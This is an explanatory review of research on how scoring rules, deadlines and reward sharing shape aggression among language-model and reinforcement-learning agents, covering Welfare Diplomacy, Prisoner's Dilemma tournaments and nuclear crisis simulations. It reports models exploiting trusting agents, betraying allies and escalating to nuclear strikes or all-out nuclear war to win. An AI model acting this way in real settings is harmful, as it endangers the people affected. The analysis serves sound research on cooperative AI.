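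Finding the best possible deviation in Diplomacy is too difficult, so they built an exploiter by hand:

1. It starts by playing like the peaceful GPT-4 agent.
2. When the other players have ten or fewer units left, or after three years, it switches to a policy that Mukobi and colleagues took from an agent trained to play standard Diplomacy without messages.
3. When it holds more than ten centres, or with two years left, it goes back to playing like GPT-4, disarms and collects points.

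One exploiter alone could gain at the other players' expense. Pairs of exploiters conquered more of the map, but their measured gain was smaller because they had to share it and weren't designed to work together.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiting country and reported the best result, which may partly reflect luck. But a better exploiter might have gained more. The researchers had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, which worked much less well.

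The peaceful players were easy to exploit. In one game, Germany captured an English home centre and then built three units. England, which had no units left, was encouraged that Germany was keeping its non-aggression pacts. France, with one unit, thanked Germany for their peaceful coexistence. Austria recognised that Germany was being aggressive but disbanded its only unit. In another game, Turkey still counted Russia among its peaceful allies after Russia had taken all of Turkey's centres.

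The GPT-4 players therefore disarmed as the theorem describes, but without the retaliation that makes disarmament stable. Conquering them earned more points than staying at peace, even though the game still scored welfare. An agent learning by trial and error among them would have had good reason to become more aggressive.

Human players also doubted that the new score would bring lasting peace when Mukobi and colleagues surveyed online Diplomacy communities before anyone had played the variant. They expected more cooperation than in the standard game, but mostly thought players would build up their forces early, disarm gradually and sometimes betray each other near the end. They considered it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an early agreement and keep it. One respondent noted that a power could form an unbreakable defensive line, disband its spare units and collect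 points safely behind it. These were guesses, but they suggest that GPT-4's rapid disarmament is not the only sensible response to the score.

### What the comparison can show

The two games have different rules for what is scored, whether anyone wins and when play ends. Mukobi and colleagues partly removed the last difference by running both versions over matched lengths and stating in the prompts for both how many years were left. A difference in the announced deadline is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in stolen centres.

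The prompts are a bigger problem. The standard prompt told the model that it was an expert playing Diplomacy but did not explain how the game is scored. The model had to rely on what it had learned about Diplomacy before the experiment, which probably included many accounts of alliances and betrayals. The welfare prompt explained the points in detail, told players to maximise their own total instead of trying to get the most, and described the points as investment in citizens' welfare. It also suggested that a player with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband some of its forces. (It did warn that players would need some military power to defend themselves and enforce agreements.)

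The models may therefore have been following a hint in the prompt instead of working out what the score rewarded. Duffy and colleagues found that more aggressive wording alone made a model hold its position less often in standard Diplomacy, so a prompt's wording can change how a model plays.

Mukobi and colleagues tested changes to the welfare prompt. One version left out the advice about trading military strength for points. Another separated the score from its pleasant name by calling the points "Oppression Points" and describing them as investment in controlling citizens. But they ran the full set of eleven changes only on Claude Instant 1.2, the weakest model in the main comparison. When they tried some of the changes on Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, welfare stayed the same or fell. All of these tests used the welfare game, so they don't measure how much of the gap between the two games came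 from the wording.

A cleaner experiment would describe both scores in equally neutral terms and change one feature at a time. For example, one version could last a fixed number of years and reward only the player with the most centres, while another rewarded each player for their own centres. A third could also subtract each player's units from that score. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of having a winner, and comparing the last two the effect of penalising units.

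Even a perfect comparison of prompts would show only how a model responds to a description of a score, not which behaviour the score reinforces when a model is trained over many games. The two could differ greatly here, because the exploiter shows that attacking could gain points, and GPT-4's players never looked for those points.

### Scoring the square root of territory

Mukobi and colleagues also considered the simpler square-root scoring of centres mentioned earlier. The square root is concave, so each extra centre adds less than the one before. A power with 12 centres gains 0.141 points by taking one more and loses 0.147 by losing one, so a fight it is equally likely to win or lose lowers its expected score.

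This is a weak deterrent for large powers, as the chance of success needed to justify a fight over one centre shows:

| Centres held | Gain from one more | Loss from one fewer | Minimum chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 1.000 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.268 | 0.318 | 54% |
| 12 | 0.141 | 0.147 | 51% |

A power with 12 centres needs only a slight advantage to make attacking worthwhile. If it can take a centre without risking any of its own, it should always do so. A power with one centre has to be much more careful. Under the sum-of-squares rule used in standard Diplomacy, by contrast, weak powers have little to lose.

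The researchers preferred welfare points to square-root scoring because they wanted to test cooperation. Under square-root scoring, players might take the neutral centres and leave their units where they are, which would be peaceful but require little cooperation. Welfare points require players to agree on how to disarm without tempting anyone to attack.

This is a good reason for choosing a benchmark, but a designer who only wants fewer attacks might prefer square-root scoring. Keeping units doesn't lower a player's score under that rule, so players can stay armed and are less exposed to the kind of exploiter that defeated GPT-4's players. However, the rule doesn't reward them for disarming. Mukobi and colleagues didn't run games with square-root scoring, so it is unclear which rule would lead to less aggression in practice.

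### Newer models and training

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used Welfare Diplomacy to study translation and did not repeat the comparison. Gemma-4-31B played all seven powers in four-year games. In some games, the powers spoke two different languages and a second model translated their messages. Players that could exchange meaningful messages achieved higher Nash welfare than players that exchanged random messages or none. Mukobi and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4-era agents did worse without messages.

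Translation mistakes may also have caused conflict between players who were scored the same way. In 46 cases, the translator turned "disarmament" into its opposite, and games with more of these mistakes had more provinces that several units tried to occupy at once. The correlation was modest (0.34) and doesn't establish a cause. Contested provinces are also a poor measure of aggression, because units can collide by accident.

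*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of strategy games for testing language models, took its Diplomacy prompts from Mukobi and colleagues. It tested models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, but combined their Diplomacy results with those from other games into scores for abilities such as social reasoning and teamwork. Those scores can't show whether the newer models attacked less when rewarded for welfare.

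Newer models may be less trusting than GPT-4 was. *CoopEval*, a benchmark for cooperation between language models, reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason before answering. Welfare Diplomacy lasts several in-game years, so players can punish defection later, and the same models might cooperate. They might also be better at retaliating than GPT-4 was.

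No one seems to have published results from agents trained on the welfare score, although *DipLLM* shows that language models can be trained on Diplomacy. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the standard game with messages, at a total cost of about $30,000. The model improved in only one of the two large training runs studied. A study of training on the welfare score would therefore need several runs, and ideally some exploiters among the opponents, to show whether agents learn to keep the peace and defend it.

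## Time horizons, deadlines and the end of the game

A standard result of game theory supports the players who expected betrayals near the end of Welfare Diplomacy. It concerns a player's horizon, which is how far ahead reward counts for them. The game's length, a deadline, the chance that play will continue and the discount factor can all set the horizon. A longer horizon often makes peace easier to keep, but it can also make attacking more worthwhile, depending largely on whether the victim can hit back.

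### A known last round

Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. Backward induction works out their play from the end:

1. In round 10, there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so both defect.
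2. In round 9, both players know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating earns no goodwill, so both defect again.
3. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and to every round before it.

Each player ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would bring. Adding rounds doesn't help as long as both players know which one is last.

The argument holds only if the players reason correctly, and trust each other to do so, through all ten steps. Against tit for tat, for example, a player would get 31 points by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, but only 13 by defecting throughout. The argument also assumes that defecting is the better choice in the last round taken alone. This isn't true in Welfare Diplomacy, where disbanding units earns points even in the final winter, so peace could be an equilibrium even though the players know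 when the game will end.

### Play with no known end

If another round is always possible, players can threaten to punish defection. The harshest version is a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a player who keeps cooperating with a grim-trigger partner earns

$$R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

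A player who defects gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff from then on:

$$T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}$$

Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\gamma \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{4-3}{4-1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Defecting gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round, so only a player that cares very little about the future would prefer it. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 13. At $\gamma = 0.2$, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25.

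A chance that the game will end has the same effect as discounting. If play stops after each round with probability $w$, and players otherwise value all rounds equally, then $\gamma = 1 - w$. The threat can sustain cooperation in this game as long as $w$ is at most $2/3$.

The threat is also believable, because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. But meeting the threshold only makes lasting cooperation possible. Permanent defection from the first round is an equilibrium at every discount factor, so even very patient players can get stuck defecting.

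### Why patient agents attacked more in Gathering

Leibo and colleagues found that patience had the opposite effect in Gathering, where agents with higher discount factors learned to shoot each other more. They reason that removing a rival brings only a delayed reward, the chance to collect apples without interference.

The invented apple patch from earlier shows how this works. Its attacker collects nothing for 10 steps, then collects at twice the peaceful rate for 25. If apples arrive as a steady flow, the discounted value of one 35-step cycle is:

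| Discount factor | Peaceful | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 apples | 0.65 apples |
| 0.99 | 2.97 apples | 4.02 apples |

The attack is worthwhile only when the discount factor is above about 0.945. A less patient agent values the apples it would gain later too little to make up for the ones it would give up now.

Greater patience can therefore make a player either less or more aggressive. If a player gains $b$ now by defecting but loses $l$ in every later round, as when defection is punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the player should refrain when $\gamma \geq b/(b+l)$. If a player loses $c$ now by attacking but gains $g$ in every later round, as when an attack leaves the attacker more apples in Gathering, the player should attack when $\gamma \geq c/(c+g)$.

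The agents in Gathering couldn't make the threat behind grim trigger. Each agent's policy picked an action from its current view of the map, so it couldn't retaliate against a player for shooting it 200 steps earlier. A player out of the game couldn't respond until it returned. The agents also learned independently, each treating the other as part of the environment, so neither accounted for the possibility that its own attacks might teach its rival to attack.

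This explanation doesn't account for why more patient agents also hunted alone more often in Wolfpack, where no agent can remove a rival. Leibo and colleagues report this result but don't explain it.

### Language models and the chance of another round

Language models can respond to a stated horizon without any training on the game. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. The temptation payoff was 5 instead of 4, which raises the minimum chance of continuing needed to sustain cooperation to 1/2. Grim trigger could therefore do so when the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, but not when it was 75%.

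Each tournament began with 24 players, two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. The prompt gave the models the payoffs, the chance of ending and the history of the match, and told them to maximise their total score. After each of five phases, strategies with higher scores gained copies and those with lower scores lost them. The newer pair of models cooperated at these rates:

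| Chance of ending | Equivalent discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory well. It almost always defected when the future hardly mattered, and the number of Gemini players rose from 2 to 16 out of 24. GPT-4o mini cooperated more in this condition than in any other, and none of its players remained by the third phase.

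Each condition ran only once, and the two models met different opponents as the population changed. But matches in the 75% condition averaged only 1.3 rounds, so most choices were opening moves, made before a player had seen its opponent move. Differences in the opponents' behaviour are therefore unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The models often mentioned the horizon in their written reasons, though not always convincingly. In one match, Gemini cited the 25% chance of the match ending as a reason to prioritise short-term points, although at that level the future still mattered enough to sustain cooperation.

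Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used the same payoffs but asked models directly what they would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous one. They repeated each question 50 times and raised the chance of stopping in steps from 1% to 50%. The effect of this shorter horizon depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 kept the same strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less willing to cooperate at the start and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after mutual defection or exploiting its partner.

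Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other, and copies of themselves, for ten rounds. When the prompt specified at least ten rounds, all five models cooperated throughout. When it specified exactly ten, four still cooperated in every round and GPT-5 defected only in the last, so none of them followed backward induction.

Four of the models didn't take even the first step of backward induction, which is to defect in the last round. Defecting then earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and the partner can't retaliate. Cooperating earns fewer points than defecting whatever the partner does, so doubts about the partner's reasoning can't justify it.

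### When an attack ends the game

Chupilkin's game, in which players either attack or do nothing, gave nearly the opposite result. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking a passive opponent scored highest, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, last, being attacked while passive. Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini in four treatments, with 20 games per model in each, or 320 games in total.

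Every game lasted at most ten periods, but only the players in the "known end" treatment knew this. The others were told that the number of periods was unknown. One treatment added a third player, and another let the two players send public messages.

| | Games with war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with one attacker | Wars with several attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 25 | 27 |
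| Known end | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 28 | 52 |
| Three players | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 | 14 | 51 |
| Messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 27 | 7 |

The share of individual players who attacked rose from 49% at baseline to 83% with a known end, and fell to 26% with messages.

At baseline, war broke out in 95% of GPT-5's games, 90% of Gemini's, 75% of GPT-5 Mini's and none of Claude Sonnet's. The first two models had little room to become more warlike when the end of the game was known, and Sonnet accounted for 20 of the 28 additional wars. The overall increase of 35 percentage points therefore combines a complete reversal in Sonnet with smaller changes in the other models.

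An attack ended the game at once, so neither side could retaliate and grim trigger was impossible. This probably helps explain why war usually came immediately or not at all. A player that stayed passive in the first period risked the worst outcome with no chance to respond. At baseline, if neither player attacked in the first period, they almost always stayed at peace.

Chupilkin attributes the universal war under a known end to backward induction. But whether the argument applies depends on numbers that the prompt didn't give. Suppose that each period pays the Prisoner's Dilemma amounts and that nobody earns anything after the game ends. In period 9, a player who expects peace now and mutual attack in period 10 can earn 3 + 1 = 4 points by waiting. The payoff for attacking a passive opponent determines what it should do:

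| Payoff for a lone attack | Best choice in period 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Wait | Peace until the last period can be an equilibrium |
| 4 | Either | Peace can last, but nobody loses by attacking |
| 5 | Attack | Peace unravels back to the first period |

All three versions fit the ranking in the prompt. If the ranking applied to the outcome of the whole game, peace would break down in every case. Immediate war is also an equilibrium even when the end is unknown, because a player that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The models' choices were therefore defensible, but the rules didn't require them.

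The models may have recognised the game as a textbook problem and given the textbook answer. When the models knew when the game would end, Chupilkin classified 27.3% of their written reasons as backward induction, compared with 1.2% at baseline. Gemini, for example, wrote that it would use backward induction and concluded that it should attack from the start. These reasons are imperfect evidence of how the models decided, because the models had to give their action before their reasoning.

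GPT-5 played in both this experiment and the one by Pal and colleagues, and it behaved very differently in each when it knew the game would last ten rounds. In Pal and colleagues' game, it cooperated for nine rounds, even though backward induction clearly implies defecting. It attacked in Chupilkin's game, where it is unclear what backward induction implies. One likely reason is that its partner could retaliate only in Pal and colleagues' game. The wording also differed. Pal and colleagues labelled the moves L and R, whereas Chupilkin called them "attack" and "do nothing".

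Wording can change a model's behavior even when it adds no new information. Pal and colleagues' standard prompt already defined the final reward as the player's total points, yet adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" led Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to defect almost always. A known end can make language models more aggressive, but neither experiment measures this effect separately from that of the rest of the prompt.

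The difference between games with and without messages appeared in the first period, when there were 33 wars with messages and 51 without. Players could not read each other's messages until later periods, so the models must have been responding to the prospect of communicating, or to the prompt's description of it. Messages may have helped to preserve peace later, but peace that survived the first period at baseline was almost as durable without them.

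### Nuclear crises with deadlines

A deadline can also encourage aggression by taking away a losing player's later chances to recover, as in Payne's nuclear crisis games. Backward induction works differently, by destroying cooperation that would benefit both players. In Payne's games, the two sides have no joint gain to lose, because one side's gain in territory is always the other's loss.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once. One state had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other had larger conventional forces. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose from the escalation ladder described earlier. Both sides moved at the same time.

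Nine games were open-ended, meaning that their scenarios set no deadline, although the models knew of a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The win counts below leave out games between copies of the same model:

| | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
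| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

The action columns show aggression better than the win columns do. Only GPT-5.2 escalated much more under a deadline. Its highest action in a typical open-ended game was around 175, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In a typical game with a deadline, its highest action was around 900, between a threat against cities and a final warning. Claude's behaviour hardly changed. It began losing under deadlines largely because GPT-5.2 now beat it 3–0, after losing to it 3–0 in open-ended games.

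One game shows why a deadline could have this effect. The scenario awarded an entire mining concession to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. A player facing certain defeat cannot lower its score by taking a risk, as in Diplomacy when draws earn no points. The same player with ten turns left could wait for a safer opportunity.

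The rules also made late gambles unusually promising. In another game, Claude led by 3.98 on turn 11 of 12, about one point short of a knockout. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won by knockout, a swing of nearly nine points. Surprise also helped, because territory depended on the gap between two simultaneous choices. GPT-5.2 had often held back, and its opponents kept predicting that it would do so again.

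Desperation at the deadline can't explain every case. Half the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early, and Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war on turn 4 of a game with a 15-turn limit.

### Nuclear use and the missing concessions

Lower levels of nuclear escalation were common with and without deadlines. Claude took at least one action at or above limited nuclear use on the escalation ladder in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the count also includes threats ranked higher on the ladder, so it can overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons.

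Escalating to this level made the opponent back down in only 4 of the 28 cases that Payne could follow to the next turn. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which range from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, in 6.9% of choices. In *Shall we play a game?*, a plain-language account of the results, Payne (2026) calls the lack of concessions perhaps the most alarming finding.

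The scoring rule is a less alarming explanation. The side that escalated further gained territory, so a side that conceded usually lost territory, and the models could see the results of earlier turns. The score didn't reward saving lives or settling the dispute. A player trying only to win had little reason to concede, and a side could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack as long as the other didn't launch one on the same turn. The result would be more worrying if models also refused to concede in games where concessions could improve their score.

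### How far the deadline explains the change

The reversal in win rates is based on very few games. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight deadline games. If deadlines made no difference to it and the games were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The figure is the same for Claude, but it isn't separate evidence because many of Claude's losses were GPT-5.2's wins. GPT-5.2 also faced Gemini, the weakest player overall, in five of its deadline games but only one of its open-ended games. The change in GPT-5.2's actions is stronger evidence, because it used the higher rungs in every deadline game.

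A more serious problem is that the scenarios changed along with the deadlines. The open-ended games mostly concerned alliances and shifts in the balance of power. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that the side to strike first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. In another, they were told that the player's government faced overthrow and that all options must be considered. These prompts would encourage nuclear escalation even without a time limit.

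Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects, but argues that the deadline is the likelier explanation because the models' styles were consistent across scenarios. Two other observations support this explanation. GPT-5.2 also escalated to nuclear use in the mining dispute, where the prompt didn't include anything about national survival. Payne also reports that it held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced, although he gives no figures for those rounds. A better test would run every scenario with and without a deadline, changing only the sentence about time.

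The winner-takes-all rule may matter as much as the deadline. If the mining concession had been divided in proportion to territory, GPT-5.2 could have kept a share without a nuclear strike, and a failed gamble would have reduced that share. Payne did not test this, because every game had a winner, however small the lead.

When GPT-5.2 played itself in an alliance crisis, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. After 40 turns, the territorial balance had moved by only 0.48, less than a tenth of the lead needed for a knockout. Two real governments might think they had managed the crisis well, but under Payne's rules one of them had lost. GPT-5.2 won no open-ended games, but because the score rewards escalation, this doesn't show that its restraint was a mistake. If every nuclear strike took points from both states, both could gain from mutual restraint.

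## Rewarding agents for each other's results

If attacks cost both sides points, each has a reason to hold back. A designer can create a similar reason without changing the events of the game, by crediting each agent with part of the other's result. With two players, the reward becomes

$$u_i = (1-s)\,r_i + s\,r_j$$

where $r_i$ is player $i$'s own result, $r_j$ is the other's, and $s$ is the weight on the other's result. At $s = 0$ each player counts only its own points, and at $s = 1/2$ both have the same objective. Relative scoring does the reverse, by putting a negative weight on the rival's result.

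### The threshold for cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, sharing changes a player's reward as follows:

| Player's reward | s = 0 | s = 1/4 | s = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player defects on a cooperator | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Player cooperates with a defector | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Defecting on a cooperator earns $4(1-s)$, which is less than 3 when $s$ is above 1/4. Cooperating with a defector earns $4s$, which is more than 1 when $s$ is above 1/4. Beyond that point cooperation is the dominant choice, meaning that it pays more whatever the other player does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, derive the same threshold, and one of 1/3 for Chicken and the Stag Hunt. (They use $s$ for the share a player keeps, so their figures are 3/4 and 2/3.)

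The same reasoning applies to attacks. In the invented apple patch, an attacker collects 143 apples and leaves a peaceful rival with 29, while two peaceful players get 100 each. Staying peaceful becomes the dominant choice when $s$ is above 3/8.

In a two-player zero-sum game, sharing rewards leaves a player's preferences unchanged if the shared fraction $s$ is below 1/2. Because $r_j = -r_i$, the player's reward after sharing is $(1-2s)\,r_i$, which is a positive multiple of the original reward. At $s = 1/2$ the reward is always zero, so the player has no preference among outcomes.

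The threshold also holds only if both players are rewarded this way. If one player has $s = 1/2$ and the other has $s = 0$, the first cooperates and scores 0, while the second defects and scores 4. Training wouldn't correct this, because the first player's reward is 2 for being exploited and only 1 for defecting back. GPT-4 agents in Welfare Diplomacy were also easy to exploit, though for different reasons.

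A more surprising objection is that concern for others can lower everyone's results. The Stag Hunt has a third equilibrium, in which each player hunts with probability $(1-3s)/2$, which leaves the other indifferent between hunting and deserting. Raising $s$ from 0 to 0.1 makes hunting more attractive, so each player must hunt less often to keep the other indifferent. The probability of hunting falls from 50% to 35%, and each player's average result falls from 2 to about 1.6.

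This equilibrium is unstable because if one player becomes slightly more likely to hunt, the other does best by always hunting. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, proves that the pattern is general. If players gradually put more weight on each other's payoffs and the equilibrium shifts smoothly in response, payoffs can't fall if the equilibrium is stable, but they do fall if it is what he calls definitely unstable. In his example of two competing firms, slight altruism raises profits at a stable equilibrium with low output and lowers them at an unstable one with high output.

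Learning agents are unlikely to stay at an unstable equilibrium for long, and in the Stag Hunt the lower probability also makes mutual hunting easier to reach. The objection therefore seems minor for trained agents, but Milchtaich defines stability by players' incentives, not by a particular learning process. He shows that altruism can still hurt everyone at equilibria that are stable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of how successful strategies spread.

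### Team rewards, guilt and envy

The simplest way to share rewards is to give all agents a common one. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a team Markov game. A common reward removes any reason to attack a teammate for its apples, but it makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, because the agent gets the same reward whether it or a teammate eats an apple. Some agents then learn to do nothing useful, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

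Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried a different approach, based on a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With $N$ players, each agent's reward is

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The $\beta$ term penalises it for having more, which they call guilt. With two players, an agent that is ahead gets $(1-\beta)r_i + \beta r_j$, which is reward sharing with $s = \beta$. An agent that is behind gets $(1+\alpha)r_i - \alpha r_j$, which is a relative score. The formula therefore produces concern for the other player when the agent is ahead and rivalry when it is behind.

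In the Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt above 1/4 removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator. The fear of being exploited remains, and envy increases it because a cooperator facing a defector now gets $-4\alpha$ instead of 0, so the formula at best turns the game into a Stag Hunt.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. The other game was a version of Harvest, the commons game described earlier. Agents in either game can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. Agents rewarded only for their own results did badly in both games.

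Guilt, the penalty for being ahead of the others, worked well in Cleanup. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned, and the group collected far more apples. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by clearing waste, because this grows apples for the others. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it.

In Harvest the results were reversed. Guilt helped only slightly, while even one envious agent among five could keep the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. These fines were a form of aggression, and they destroyed a great deal of the group's reward. More apples therefore came with more attacks, as in the original commons game.

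Envy can also produce attacks that don't benefit the group. In a small test game, one agent could press a button that removed a richer neighbour's uneaten apples. The agent gained no apples by pressing it, so a selfish agent had no reason to do so, but envious agents pressed it anyway.

These penalties seem to work largely because they arrive early. Over-harvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, so an ordinary learner struggles to link the damage to the over-harvesting. The penalty comes while the agent is taking too much. When Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared.

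The paper acknowledges that guilty agents are "quite exploitable". Guilt produced cooperation only when nearly every agent in the group had it, whereas a single envious agent could discipline selfish ones. Agents may need some capacity for aggression to defend cooperation against selfish players.

### Preferences as an angle

Psychologists describe how people divide rewards between themselves and others as their social value orientation. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists competitive people, who maximise their lead over others, prosocial people, who maximise the total, and altruists, who maximise what others get. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward. They computed an angle from the average reward of the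 others, $\bar r_{-i}$, and the agent's own:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad u_i = r_i - w\,|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta|$$

An agent that gets 2 points while the others average 1 has a reward angle of 27°. A target angle of 0° is selfish, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means that all the reward goes to others. The weight $w$ sets how large the penalty is for missing the target.

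The angle depends only on the ratio of the other agents' rewards to the agent's own, so an agent with a target of 90° can reach it by giving up its own apples, even if this does little for the others.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. Some populations were uniform, and others mixed agents with different targets around an average:

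| Population | Total reward, Harvest | Equality, Harvest | Total reward, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all agents get the same amount. The pure altruists collected plenty of apples in Harvest, but most went to a few agents. Each agent was rewarded for the apples the others ate, but some agents had to eat them, and a minority specialised in doing so.

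McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps agents avoid this split. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. The two kinds of population share only one average, 45°, and mixing made little difference there. Much of the improvement may come from a target that is generous but not extreme, rather than from diversity.

Early in training, the selfish populations fired so often that total rewards were negative, but they soon learned to stop. The shooter loses a point for each fine and the target can keep eating, so fining lacks the benefit that made shooting worthwhile in Gathering. Self-interest was therefore enough to end the attacks, though the agents continued to over-harvest.

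All these agents had fixed preferences. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), Bowen Baker instead randomised how much agents valued one another's rewards and made those preferences uncertain. As the title indicates, reciprocity and teams emerged. Reciprocity may protect agents from exploitation, because an agent can return good treatment without being generous to everyone.

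### Payments and contracts

The methods above change the reward an agent is trained to maximize. An agent can also give away part of the reward it actually earns, which changes other agents' incentives. In an invented example, one selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to giving the other 40% of its points. The recipient now does better by cooperating, even if the giver defects, because it gets 1.6 of the giver's 4 points instead of the 1.4 it would get if both defected. The giver defects and keeps 2.4. Both players get more than the 1 point each would get from mutual defection without the commitment, but less than the 3 each would get from mutual cooperation.

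Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that learn whom to pay and for what:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another according to their current payment rules.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more from the game and the payments together.
3. The agents play again with the new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment rule to raise its own game reward in the second episode, after allowing for the cost of paying.

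The second episode matters because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. When Yang and colleagues treated paying as an ordinary action, agents succeeded in some training runs and failed in others.

One test of the method was a game in which one agent must lose a point by pulling a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10 points. Ordinary learners never managed this, but agents that could reward each other came close to the best possible total of 9. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

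An agent can also exploit another by rewarding it. When Yang and colleagues paired an agent that could give rewards with an ordinary learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the first agent defected and rewarded the learner for cooperating, much as in the invented example. The learner is worse off if the rewards are worth less to it than the points it loses. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing such rewards, and recipients in their setup can't refuse them.

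A contract can tie transfers of reward to particular actions. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell studied such agreements in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that a lone defector gives its victim 2 points. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 2 points instead of 4, and being exploited earns 2 instead of 0. Each player now scores more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so two selfish players would sign the contract.

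Willis and colleagues point out that contracts of this kind are hard to write for complex games because they have to cover every combination of actions in every situation. They prefer a single agreement to exchange fixed shares of future rewards, which requires the players to measure results but not to define defection. Both kinds of agreement need enforcement, for instance by courts or by software that transfers the payment automatically.

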